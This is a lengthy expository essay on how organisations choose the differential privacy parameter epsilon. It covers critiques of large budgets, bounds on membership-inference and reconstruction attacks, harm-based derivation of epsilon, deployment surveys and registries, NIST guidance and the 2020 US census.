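Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues think differential privacy works for its original purpose, answering statistical queries about a database, with ε at 1 or below. They object to using it to publish individual records, collect data from phones or train neural networks, where engineers often raise ε to keep the results useful.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues come closest to a mathematical objection when they remark that differential privacy assumes independent records. The inequality itself holds for any pair of neighbouring datasets, whether or not the records are independent. But when records are related, hiding one may do little for the person they describe. Their example is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without uploading their data. If a phone holds a year of its owner's fitness measurements and the guarantee protects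 one measurement, the owner gets little protection. Engineers can fix this bad choice of privacy unit by protecting the whole phone's data, which requires more noise.

Critics also object to large values of δ. Abadi and colleagues' influential 2016 experiments with private training used 50,000 images and a δ of 10⁻⁵. That δ would allow a procedure that publishes a random image in full about once in every two runs. Private training does not publish images at random, so the objection shows how weak the definition can be at this δ without showing that the training method leaks this way.

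The objection to large values of ε is harder to answer. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, point out that a yes-or-no survey at ε = 8 can record the true answer 99.97% of the time. Cyffers replies that the same ε protects better when there are many possible answers, but that doesn't help a patient whose secret is whether they have a particular disease.

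They make the same point about attackers who try to work out whose data a model was trained on. An attacker's advantage is the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies, minus the share of other records that the attacker wrongly identifies as training records. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues cite an upper limit of e^ε − 1, which is above 1 for any ε over 0.69 and so rules out nothing. This makes the guarantee look weaker than it is. Because the definition applies in both directions, the advantage can be at most

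(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

when δ is zero. The limit is 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.76 at ε = 2 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. So an ε of 1 does restrict this attacker, but at ε = 8 the theorem allows almost perfect success.

With guarantees this loose, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues argue, engineers have to measure leaks directly. They compared private training with two ordinary methods for stopping a model from memorizing its training data: dropout, which randomly disconnects neurons during training, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters. These are some of their results for a network trained on CIFAR-10:

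| Training method | Test accuracy | Attacker's measured advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 0.64 |
| Dropout (25%) and L2 regularization | 71.8% | 0.10 |
| Private training, ε = 0.11 | 26.6% | 0.12 |
| Private training, ε = 8 | 44.0% | 0.09 |
| Private training, ε = 483 | 49.9% | 0.10 |

The ordinary methods seem to protect just as well and give a much better model. But the attacks' measured advantage hardly changes between ε = 0.11 and ε = 483, so they may be too crude to detect a difference in protection. On the digit dataset MNIST, the advantage at ε = 0.11 was 0.20, well above the theorem's limit of about 0.06. An implementation error could explain this, but so could chance, because the researchers report the highest score from many attacks on many subsets of the data. They acknowledge that attacks can only give a lower limit on how much a model leaks.

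A bigger problem with such tests is that averages hide the people most at risk, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) show in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. They examined 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, using an attack that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the images outside the training data. The attack identified about 4% of training images overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled or unusual, such as a boat on land. In a hospital's data, the equivalent might be a patient with a rare disease.

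Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that come without proofs, using attacks designed for each defence and aimed at the most vulnerable kinds of records. Earlier evaluations had underestimated the leaks by a factor of about ten. Private training with only a little noise protected these records better than any of the five, at similar accuracy. The study didn't cover dropout or L2 regularization, so it doesn't directly refute Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, but it makes their average-case comparison much less convincing.

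Aerni and colleagues describe the formal guarantee of their own privately trained model as vacuous, and note that reaching very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 can require an ε above 100 million. Their experiments are a good reason to train with clipping and noise, but all the evidence that the model protects its training data comes from the attacks they ran, not from the guarantee. A safety case for such a model should cite those attacks and leave out ε.

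### Social choices inside a technical number

In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) focus more on who chooses a parameter's value. A parameter lets computer scientists publish a general method without settling a social dispute, such as how much accuracy to give up for privacy. Whoever deploys the method then settles the dispute by picking a value, and the lawyers and regulators responsible for the system often don't understand what that value does.

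Robust training is one of their examples. A model that must ignore larger changes to its input loses the ability to make fine distinctions, and the resulting mistakes may affect some groups more than others. If a law required a model to be both accurate and robust, the engineer who set the radius (the size of the changes the model must ignore) would in effect decide how much accuracy and how much robustness the public got.

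Legislators can easily debate a rule that between three and seven of the first ten search results must have some property, because any of them can understand it. The meaning of ε is much less clear. Judson and Feigenbaum show that a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time satisfy the limit for ε = 1.61, though few people would call those coins nearly indistinguishable.

A bad ε is also hard to expose. When the US standards agency NIST ran a competition for new encryption methods, one researcher broke a candidate called Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop, and NIST didn't select it. Nobody can refute a choice of ε = 8 so conclusively. An attack may show that it fails to protect certain data from a certain attacker, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what people value. Researchers have given little attention to how to choose ε. Judson and Feigenbaum mention a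 survey of about 225 variants of differential privacy that has only one short paragraph on the subject.

Dalrymple and colleagues' defence of written assumptions applies here too, since critics can at least challenge a published ε. Older anonymization methods also involved social choices, but often left them unstated. Judson and Feigenbaum themselves think differential privacy has almost certainly brought real privacy gains, including in the US census. But a regulator can't challenge a number without knowing what it means. Judson and Feigenbaum propose guides for lawyers and policymakers that explain which consequences of a technology depend on which parameters. A hospital could do something similar in its safety case by stating both the chance of exposure that its ε allows and how much accuracy it would lose with a smaller ε.

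### What users hear

Cullen and colleagues' charge of "security theater" is about this gap in understanding. They fear that a company that believes its model is certifiably robust will neglect its other defences. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but they think the false confidence could outweigh the benefit, especially when marketing presents a certificate as proof that a model resists attack.

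They base this argument on how researchers describe certificates and give no example of a company dropping its other defences. Mangal and colleagues say that few companies use certified defences, so the charge is better read as a warning than as a finding. It is also no reason to withhold a certificate from engineers who understand its limits.

Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to state those limits clearly and to study how certificates fit into a company's wider security. They want comparisons of each method's computing time and memory use, and tests on data closer to real use than the standard image collections. They also want shared code that outsiders can audit, and cite OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy, as a model.

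Privacy critics make a similar complaint about labels. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues call it "deceptive" to describe systems with very weak parameters as differentially private. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) adds that most teams that use very large privacy budgets (ε sometimes above 50) still advertise their data as protected and see no need to test it for leaks. Developers could answer this objection without new mathematics by publishing ε, δ and the privacy unit, along with the results of strong attacks.

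An expert panel has since recommended such testing for synthetic data, meaning artificial records from a model trained on real ones. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), 13 privacy specialists anonymously scored a set of statements over three rounds. They agreed that ε does not adequately measure how exposed people are unless it is close to 0, and that developers should test differentially private synthetic data in the same way as any other synthetic data.

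Two of the 13 were unsure about this statement, and the main reservation in their comments was that "small" would be a fairer requirement than "close to 0". Researchers don't agree on what counts as small. Pilgram and colleagues found published work that treats values anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 10 as low or acceptable. The panel included Domingo-Ferrer and Krishnamurty Muralidhar, who co-wrote the 2022 critique, so its verdict isn't fully independent of that critique.

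The panel's preferred tests also need a threshold. One of them measures how well an attacker can tell who was in the original data, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Pilgram and colleagues proposed 0.2 as a starting point for an acceptable level, and the panel concluded that it was uncertain about this value. Some comments objected to any default because the acceptable level depends on the context, and others found too little evidence for 0.2. This supports Cyffers's view that the difficulty lies in privacy risk itself. A hospital that replaces ε with a measurement of leakage still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable for its patients.

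## The case for deriving the parameter from a stated harm

Cyffers and the critics of large privacy budgets agree that nobody can tell from ε alone how much harm a patient might suffer. Some researchers would therefore have a hospital first state how much harm it is willing to tolerate, and then compute the ε that keeps the harm below that level. A guarantee with an ε chosen this way can support a decision to release a model, because a reviewer can check both the arithmetic and the estimate of harm behind it. If ε came from convention, or from whatever made the model accurate enough, the proof is equally valid, but the reviewer has no stated limit on harm to compare it with.

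The calculation needs a formula that converts ε into a measure of harm a patient could care about. Researchers have derived several, and they don't all permit the same ε.

### What an attacker can come to believe

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a probability p that a certain patient has a disease. The odds are p/(1 − p). With δ at zero, no published result can be more than e^ε times as likely under one version of the patient's record as under another, so seeing the result multiplies the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. Converting the odds back into a probability gives the highest belief the attacker can reach from the patient's own record:

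e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p)

An attacker's 10% suspicion can rise to 23% at ε = 1 and to 99% at ε = 7. Damien Desfontaines concludes from such figures that values above 5 don't look great.

The hospital can also run the formula backwards. If q is the highest belief it will tolerate, then ε can be at most

ln[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ]

To keep an attacker's suspicion from rising from 10% to more than 20%, the hospital needs an ε of 0.81 or less. If the attacker starts at 1%, the same 20% limit allows an ε of up to 3.2. If the attacker starts above 20%, the suspicion already exceeds the limit, and no choice of ε can prevent that.

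Limiting the increase in belief may therefore make more sense. Whatever the starting point, belief can rise by at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). At ε = 1 the largest possible rise is 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%, and at ε = 7 it is 94 points.

### How well an attacker can pick out members

Whether someone's record was in the training data can be sensitive in itself, for instance if all the records come from a cancer clinic. An attacker testing for this can miss a member or wrongly flag an outsider, and differential privacy limits how small both error rates can be at once. Cyffers states the limit as a sum: either error rate multiplied by e^ε, plus the other error rate, is always at least 1 − δ.

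If the test wrongly flags a share a of outsiders, this rule yields the earlier limit on the share of members it correctly flags, e^ε · a + δ, and also a second one:

1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − a)

The lower of the two upper bounds applies. At ε = 1 and a = 50%, the first is above 100%, so it rules out nothing, but the second is about 82%.

At larger values of ε, these formulas make private training look worse than it is. They describe the leakiest procedure that could satisfy a single pair of ε and δ, but an actual training run satisfies many pairs, with δ shrinking as ε grows. Each pair rules out some attacks, and together they give the trade-off curve, which shows the highest true-positive rate any attack can reach at each false-positive rate.

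A single (ε, δ) pair can greatly overstate the risk compared with the full privacy curve. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines the settings of a published image classifier with a stated ε of 8. Based on the pair alone, an attack that wrongly flags 10% of non-members as part of the training data could correctly flag more than 99.9% of members. The curve shows that it can flag at most 61%. That would still be a serious leak if the worst case occurred, but the guarantee now puts a meaningful limit on the attack.

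### How often an attacker can rebuild a record

Sometimes membership is public and the contents of the record are the secret. Everyone may know that a person uses a social network, for example, but not what is in their private photos. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, considered an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct it. Let κ be the attacker's chance of success by guessing, without looking at the model. With δ at zero, access to the model can raise the chance to at most

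κ · e^ε

Suppose the secret is a four-digit number on a licence plate in a photo. A blind guess succeeds one time in 10,000. Access to the model can raise that chance to at most 0.55% at ε = 4 and 11% at ε = 7. To keep it below 1%, the owner of the data needs an ε of at most 4.6. If the attacker has already seen three of the digits, κ, the chance of guessing the number without the model, is one in ten. At ε = 4 the formula then gives a bound above 1, which doesn't limit the attacker's chance of success.

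The experiments show the same dependence on what the attacker already knows. Balle and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct images from the parameters of small image classifiers. It worked on ordinary classifiers but failed on privately trained ones, even at large ε, partly because the attack was weak. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, gave the attacker every intermediate update from training and got far better reconstructions at large ε. Their attack still needed an ε above 100 to do well on handwritten digits, and above 1,000 on the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10. An attacker with a shortlist of ten candidate images succeeded at a much smaller ε.

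Hayes and colleagues also used the details of the training run to calculate a limit on how often an attack could succeed, and their best attack came close to it. With ten equally likely candidates, ε = 4 and 100 training steps, the limit was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and about 35% when each step used 99%. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time in the first case and about 32% in the second. So two models with the same ε can expose their training data to quite different degrees.

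A hospital doesn't need a separate analysis for each threat. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved that the same trade-off curve bounds an attacker's success at singling someone out, inferring a disease or rebuilding a record. To find the limit for any of these attacks, the hospital takes the attacker's chance of success without the release, treats it as a false-positive rate, and reads the curve at that point.

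They applied this to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an ε of 10.6 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. By a standard calculation, the release could add more than 99 percentage points to an attacker's chance of inferring something about a person. For the same data and noise, an older refinement lowers this limit to 73 points, and the trade-off curve lowers it to 52.

### What taking part may cost

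*Differential Privacy* (Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) starts from bad events and what they cost, rather than from what an attacker believes. It points out that a patient may not care about the attacker's beliefs unless the attacker acts on them, and that the attacker will usually reach much the same conclusion whether or not a particular person took part in the study.

Let E be the cost that a person expects from such events if they stay out of the study. Taking part makes each event at most e^ε times as likely, so it adds at most (e^ε − 1) · E to the expected cost. If someone sets a limit B on that addition, ε can be at most

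ln(1 + B/E)

In one example, students fear that a leak of their grades will cost them $12,500 in pay. Hsu and colleagues assume a one in a thousand chance of this even for a student who stays out, so the expected loss E is $12.50. They allow $10 of added harm per student, which limits ε to at most 0.59. The table applies the same $10 limit to their other examples.

| Feared event | Cost | Chance if the person stays out | E | Largest ε |
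|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer learns that someone smokes | $1,274 | 20% | $254.80 | 0.04 |
| School record leaks | $12,500 | 0.1% | $12.50 | 0.59 |
| Anonymous account loses its anonymity | $100,000 | 0.001% | $1.00 | 2.4 |
| Film ratings leak | $2,500 | 0.01% | $0.25 | 3.7 |

The account holder has more at stake than the smoker ($100,000 compared with $1,274) but gets a weaker guarantee, because differential privacy limits how much a risk can multiply, and eleven times a tiny risk is still small. Here the chance of exposure could rise from 1 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000, which adds $10 to the account holder's expected loss. A dissident who writes under a false name might not think a dollar figure is the right way to measure that increase in risk.

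A nonzero δ increases the expected cost by at most δ times the worst possible cost. For the person with $100,000 at stake, a δ of 10⁻⁵ adds at most a dollar.

Putting a price on risk can also make a private study look cheaper than an ordinary one. To estimate a proportion from film ratings, Hsu and colleagues calculate that a private study would need 20,000 participants but would owe them only about $40 in total for the added risk. An ordinary study would need at least 115 participants and would owe them about $575 if it exposed one in 500 of them. Hsu and colleagues call their cost model for the ordinary study very crude.

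Naldi and D'Acquisto (2015), in *Differential Privacy*, derive ε from how precisely a reader should be able to estimate a true count from the published one, rather than from a harm. If the estimate should have an 80% chance of being within 20% of a true count of 100, their formula gives an ε of 0.08. But the formula uses the true count, which the noise is supposed to hide. It also gives a smaller ε for larger counts, although people in a large group aren't obviously in more danger.

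*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2023) describes a method that shows the person choosing ε which people in the dataset would be most exposed relative to the others. In a study with 56 participants, those who had this information chose more consistent values. Values can be consistent and still all be too high. An ε chosen by looking at the data can also leak information, so publishing it requires an additional private procedure.

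### Setting the noise directly

Engineers usually pick ε and δ, add enough noise to satisfy them, and only then work out which attacks remain possible. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), the engineer first states a limit on attack success, and a program then searches for the smallest amount of noise whose trade-off curve stays within that limit.

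Suppose the hospital decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders may correctly flag at most 10% of its patients. The simple limit e^ε · a + δ would require an ε of about 2.3. If the hospital releases a single statistic with Gaussian noise and a δ of 10⁻⁵, the trade-off curve shows that an ε of about 4.6 meets the same requirement, with little more than half the noise.

Kulynych and colleagues found in 2024 that this approach reduced the noise by up to a factor of two. When they trained GPT-2, an older language model, to judge whether a text was positive or negative, accuracy rose by as much as 18.3 percentage points at the same stated risk. This is a large gain for a change in arithmetic, but a model trained with less noise does leak more. The cruder formula had accidentally left a safety margin, which the new method removes.

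Kulynych and colleagues recommend limiting the attacker's true-positive rate at a chosen low false-positive rate, as in the hospital's example, rather than limiting the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. An attacker who wants to be sure of a few victims cares about performance at low false-positive rates, and a limit on the largest advantage does little to control that. In the worst case they constructed, setting the noise for an advantage of 0.5 gave the attacker a true-positive rate about 30 percentage points higher, at a 10% false-positive rate, than the usual method would. They leave open what the two rates should be, and whether a common scientific threshold such as 5% would fit data protection law.

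A reviewer also needs to see the curve. Gomez and colleagues think it would be ideal to publish all of it but consider this impractical. They propose publishing one number, μ, from which anyone can redraw a slightly pessimistic version. A guarantee of μ means that recognising a member is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate a is then

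Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in randomized smoothing. At μ = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can catch at most 9% of members. At μ = 2 it is 37%.

Values of μ can be compared between datasets, but values of ε often can't. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 with a δ of 10⁻⁹ protects slightly better than ε = 6 with a δ of 10⁻⁵. Gomez and colleagues provide a quick check of whether μ describes a procedure well. If the procedure passes, μ overstates the attacker's greatest advantage by at most two percentage points. Private training usually passes, but randomized response doesn't. If engineers have proved only a single pair of ε and δ for a method, with a nonzero δ, there may be no valid μ. In such cases, they would publish the tightest guarantee available, such as a table of points on the curve.

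### A hospital that already has a large ε

Organisations often start with a model that is useless unless ε is large, rather than with a stated harm. Ted's hypothetical hospital first lowers ε from 42 to 21 by redoing the accounting. This is possible because the total is only an upper limit, and a lower limit may be provable for the same program with better theorems.

The next step is to work out the guarantee for units smaller than a whole patient. In this example, each visit has an ε of 7 and each diagnosis an ε of 2. Three-quarters of the patients made only one visit, so the ε of 7 applies to everything the hospital holds on them. Another 15% made two visits and have an ε of 14.

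This breakdown is useful but less reassuring than it looks. With an ε of 7, a 10% suspicion about a visit can still become near certainty. The figure for a diagnosis is much better, though an illness that appears in two diagnoses has a combined ε of 4.

The proof assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power and perfect background knowledge, so the hospital then tests the model with realistic attacks before someone makes a judgment. Ted warns that many such tests are deeply flawed and recommends getting expert help.

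The hospital can't tell from any of these steps when to stop, because it chose ε to get the accuracy it wanted before anyone asked about harm. Stating the harm first would give it a stopping point. If the hospital had decided in advance that a 10% suspicion about a diagnosis must not rise above 20%, it would need an ε of 0.81 or less per diagnosis, and a model with an ε of 2 would fail.

### The same derivation for a radius or an input region

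For a robustness radius, an engineer who is worried about accidents could start with the error of the sensor. If each value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is typically off by one step on the scale of 0 to 255, the image as a whole moves by about 1.5. The radius of 1.16 in the earlier example wouldn't cover that. (Random errors rarely push an image in the most damaging direction, so a certificate for 1.5 would demand more than the sensor requires.)

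For attacks, the engineer needs to know how much harder it is for an attacker to move the image a greater distance. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels can move it by as much as 17. If attackers can use stickers, moving the image further takes them almost no extra effort, and a radius of 1.16 would need some other argument for why they would stay within it.

A manufacturer would have to base the verified input region on the operating conditions, the situations in which people will use the system. If a proof rules out failure inside the region, the chance of failure is at most the chance that an input falls outside it. A manufacturer that tolerates one failure in a million uses, and can't predict what happens outside the region, needs a region that contains all but one in a million inputs. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to sample about three million representative inputs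 and find none outside the region.

### Cryptographic keys as a precedent

Hsu and colleagues suggest that privacy researchers could learn from cryptography, where standards are public and engineers choose parameters to defend against known attacks. An attacker trying all 2¹²⁸ possible values of a 128-bit key, at a billion billion guesses per second, would need about ten trillion years.

Standards bodies also revisit their choices. The US encryption standard from the 1970s used 56-bit keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a key in under three days, and in 2001 NIST adopted a replacement with keys of at least 128 bits. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a new standard meant to resist quantum computers, and NIST didn't adopt it. The key-exchange standard NIST published in August 2024 relies on the mathematics of lattices (regular grids of points). In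 March 2025 NIST selected a backup, HQC, which relies on different mathematics, in case someone finds a weakness in the first.

A hospital could follow this example by publishing its estimate of harm, adding a margin and saying what would make it reconsider. But the margin would have a much greater drawback for the hospital, because halving ε roughly doubles the noise, while doubling the length of a key squares the attacker's work and barely slows down the user.

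A key size also depends on how good attacks are today, whereas no future attack can break a correct differential privacy bound. The estimate of harm used to choose the privacy parameter can still go out of date, for instance when a data broker starts selling records that raise attackers' initial suspicions. Cryptographers can treat any practical break as unacceptable without asking what each message is worth, but a useful private release always leaks a little information, so someone has to decide how much that leakage matters.

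Engineers trust both large values of ε and cryptographic key sizes mainly because known attacks fail. But cryptographers have spent decades publicly attacking the same few algorithms, and few models get that kind of scrutiny before release.

### When the estimates are uncertain

Each of these calculations needs a number that nobody knows precisely. Hsu and colleagues admit that there is no fully rigorous way to find E. In their school example, assuming a 1% chance of a leak instead of 0.1% lowers the largest acceptable ε from 0.59 to 0.08. Balle and colleagues say that the definition of a successful reconstruction is a policy question, to be settled for each application by asking what leak would significantly harm the person.

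The attacker's starting point is just as uncertain. Kulynych and colleagues (2025) give the example of medical data that includes HIV status. A marketer who isn't targeting anyone in particular might guess from how common HIV is in the population, while a journalist could look up a patient's background and start with a better guess. An organisation could make its release look safe by assuming an attacker who knows very little, but Kulynych and colleagues warn that this would be privacy theatre. For high-risk releases, such as public models, they suggest using the worst case over all starting points.

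Even with the right starting point, the result can sound alarming or harmless depending on how it is stated, so a safety case should give both the absolute and the relative increase. Suppose an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of success without the release. At μ = 1.5, the release can raise this to at most 1.3%, which is little more than one percentage point higher but about 130 times the original chance.

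As Cyffers would expect, deriving ε from harm still leaves a hard question, which is how much an attacker already knows. But even an uncertain estimate can settle a decision. Suppose the hospital wants no attacker to become more than 50% sure of a diagnosis, and thinks attackers might start anywhere from 1% to 30% sure. The largest acceptable ε is 4.6 for an attacker who starts at 1% and 0.85 for one who starts at 30%. The hospital's ε of 21 for a whole patient is too high anywhere in that range, so it can be rejected without a more exact estimate. Its ε of 2 for a single diagnosis is low enough against an attacker who starts at 10% but not against one who starts at 30%, so the hospital would need to find out how much insurers and employers already know about its patients.

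## How organisations choose privacy budgets

Few organisations seem to derive ε from a stated harm. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, searched academic databases and company blogs for uses of differential privacy and reviewed 140 documents in detail. Of these, 81 were academic studies that applied the method, 42 described systems that companies, governments or non-profits had deployed, and 17 gave background. They recorded the ε in each application and any reason its creators gave for choosing that value.

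The median ε was 0.1 in academic studies, 2.7 in companies, and 5.8 in governments and non-profits. The reasons were:

| Reason given for ε | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic studies (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Arbitrary | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Precedent or common practice | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Balance between privacy and usefulness | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Privacy or accuracy requirement set in advance | 5 | 4 | 5 |
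| Policy, law or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Among the academic studies, 59% gave no reason for their choice of ε, compared with 25% of the company deployments. A researcher who tests an algorithm at ε = 1 may not be protecting anyone, so omitting the reason does little direct harm. But Khavkin and Toch worry that companies that adopt the research will also adopt its arbitrary values.

None of the categories covers a measured attack. A limit on harm would belong with the requirements set in advance, but all the examples Khavkin and Toch quote from that category concern accuracy, such as an error of 1%.

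The survey covers only organisations that published something, so the share of all deployments without a public reason is probably higher. With only ten governments and non-profits, a single deployment changes that group's percentages by ten points. The medians also mix different privacy units. Khavkin and Toch converted values to a daily ε where they could, but did not convert one-off releases such as a census. A company that allows an ε of 2.7 a day could reach 81 in a month, so the medians don't show that companies protect people better than governments do.

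Individual deployments show little sign that organisations choose smaller values of ε for more sensitive data. Microsoft used a total ε of 0.2 for statistics on US broadband coverage and 12 for synthetic records based on victims of human trafficking. Google's phone keyboard predicts the next word with an ε of 0.994 for Brazilian Portuguese and 6.827 for German, although what people type in German is presumably no less sensitive. Leaving aside a tiny δ, an attacker's odds can be multiplied by at most 2.7 with the Portuguese model and 922 with the German one.

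Recurve, an energy company, published statistics from household electricity meters at ε = 6.8 per day. It chose this value to meet an accuracy target, and also described itself as "erring on the side of caution".

### Borrowing a number

Six of the 32 companies justified their choice of ε by what others had done. Apple wrote that its values were consistent with those proposed by the research community. Apple's values ranged from 2 to 8 a day for each use, far above the academic median of 0.1. The comparison is a little unfair to Apple because it adds noise on each phone before collecting any data, which protects people from Apple itself but requires a larger ε for the same accuracy.

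Israel's Ministry of Health aimed for a total privacy budget below 10 when it released synthetic birth records, and used earlier releases listed on a blog as its benchmark.

Citing the ε values used elsewhere can be a weak way to justify a privacy budget. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) defends an ε of about 13.4 for a model that predicts heart disease, partly by citing an ε of about 8 for Apple's keyboard and 17.14 for the US census. But Apple's figure concerns what people type on their phones, and the census collects basic facts such as age, sex and race, so neither value helps assess what might happen to a heart patient if someone learned about their condition. Pilgram and colleagues argue more generally that two datasets with the same ε are very likely to differ in how vulnerable they are.

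The heart study also argues that an ε below 1 typically makes such a model no better than guessing, and that the main threat is a server trying to reconstruct exact patient records. The argument about the server is closer to what a safety case needs, because testers can attempt the reconstruction and report how well it works.

Precedent can also push ε upwards. Khavkin and Toch found that ε has tended to rise over time among both companies and governments. An organisation that only checks whether its ε falls within the existing range has no reason to resist that trend, and its value then becomes part of the range that the next organisation checks against.

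### What practitioners say

In 2016 Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and the researchers Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed 11 people from seven organisations that were using it. They found no consensus on how to choose ε, or even on how to approach the question in a principled way. Their 2019 paper, subtitled "Expose Your Epsilons!", proposed a public registry where organisations would record their choices and the reasons for them.

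Experts still disagreed about suitable values of ε in 2024. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 of them that year about a possible privacy label, similar to the nutrition label on food. The values they suggested ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five experts thought 4 or less was common or ideal. One said that above 10 there is "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for data with many attributes.

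The experts agreed much more about what a label should disclose. All of them wanted it to include the privacy parameters, and seven said that people often overlook the privacy unit. Dibia and colleagues describe a data release that stated its unit so confusingly that even specialists thought the guarantee was weaker than it was, until the creators clarified it. Eleven of the 12 experts liked the idea of a standard label, but readers would still have to decide whether the disclosed ε was acceptable.

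Two experts thought it was very important to report the results of real attacks. One said that when budgets are large, "every theoretical guarantee you can provide is almost trivial", so evidence that the noise achieved something has to come from attacks. The same expert feared that organisations would report average results and play down the worst cases.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) reports a study in which 16 practitioners each spent about an hour using a prototype registry of 21 real deployments. One task was to plan a new deployment. Most participants looked for similar earlier deployments and borrowed from them, but they judged similarity differently. Some matched the type of output, such as summary statistics, and others matched the subject or size of the data.

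One participant would take an ε lower than that of a similarly sensitive release as a sign of "doing something right". Another would aim for the strictest 5% or 10% of deployments, if accuracy allowed. Both approaches would at least push ε down, but they still compare one organisation's value with another's, and two participants warned that popular choices may be bad ones. One imagined an organisation explaining, "Why did we do this? Well, because everyone else was doing it." Another participant wanted entries to state concretely what risk the organisation had worried about, which would make them much more useful to someone writing a safety case.

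The practitioners also tended to think better of deployments that disclosed more, even though the researchers had told them that the amount of disclosure wasn't a measure of quality. Disclosure lets outsiders find mistakes, but describing a weak guarantee thoroughly doesn't make it stronger. Some participants thought companies would stay out of the registry for fear of criticism or regulatory trouble. The researchers recruited a small sample through their own contacts, so the study can show how practitioners reason but not how common each habit is.

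OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, announced a working registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office are among the organisations that have reported their own deployments, according to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS).

NIST has proposed hosting a community-driven registry of differential privacy deployments. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* in September 2025, and the public could comment until December. The group was still revising it in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. In February 2026, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) gave August 2026 as the approximate date for NIST to launch its version. Under that plan, an editorial board would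 check that entries were complete but would not judge the quality of a deployment, so an entry would document an organisation's choice of ε without endorsing it.

### What NIST asks evaluators to check

NIST's guidelines, SP 800-226, don't set a value for ε either. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais arrange what an evaluator should check as a pyramid. The top level contains ε and the privacy unit, which most directly measure the strength of the guarantee. The levels below it cover the correctness of the algorithm, the accuracy and bias of its results, and side channels, which are indirect leaks such as the time a computation takes. The levels towards the bottom cover security, access control, who can query the data, whom the organisation trusts, and the risks of collecting the data.

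Each level depends on those below it, and under the draft, evaluators should examine every one. So a reviewer who accepts a hospital's ε still has to ask who can open the original scans.

The draft reports a consensus that ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases, but says the protection from larger values is less clear. Some experiments have found that values towards 20 don't always provide meaningful privacy, though they may in some situations. The draft lists how to set ε as an open question. When NIST published the final version in March 2025, it quoted co-author Gary Howarth as saying, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

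A hospital with an ε of 1 could therefore cite the draft as evidence of an expert consensus, though it would still have to check that its data isn't an exception. It couldn't cite the draft this way if its ε were 21. Near and Darais hoped their work would lead to standards and certification, which would let people without technical training rely on a certifier's judgment. Such a standard would have to specify which parameter settings are acceptable.

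### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau has explained its choice of ε in unusual detail. Federal law requires it to keep people's answers confidential. For the 2010 census, it protected data on small areas mainly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. Its staff later tested this protection by trying to rebuild individual records from the published tables.

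Each table limits what the underlying records can be. Suppose a city block has only one male resident. If one table shows a man aged 40 on the block and another shows an Asian man, they must be the same person. With billions of published figures, a computer can reconstruct a list of residents for the whole country. In the Bureau's reconstruction, 46% of the records exactly matched a confidential record on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The staff then linked the list to commercial databases that contained names, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

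The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the experiment had no control group. Their simulation suggested that chance could account for most of the matches, because a made-up person with a random age and sex will often match somebody on a crowded block. The objection was serious because the Bureau had presented the match rates as evidence that the old protections had failed.

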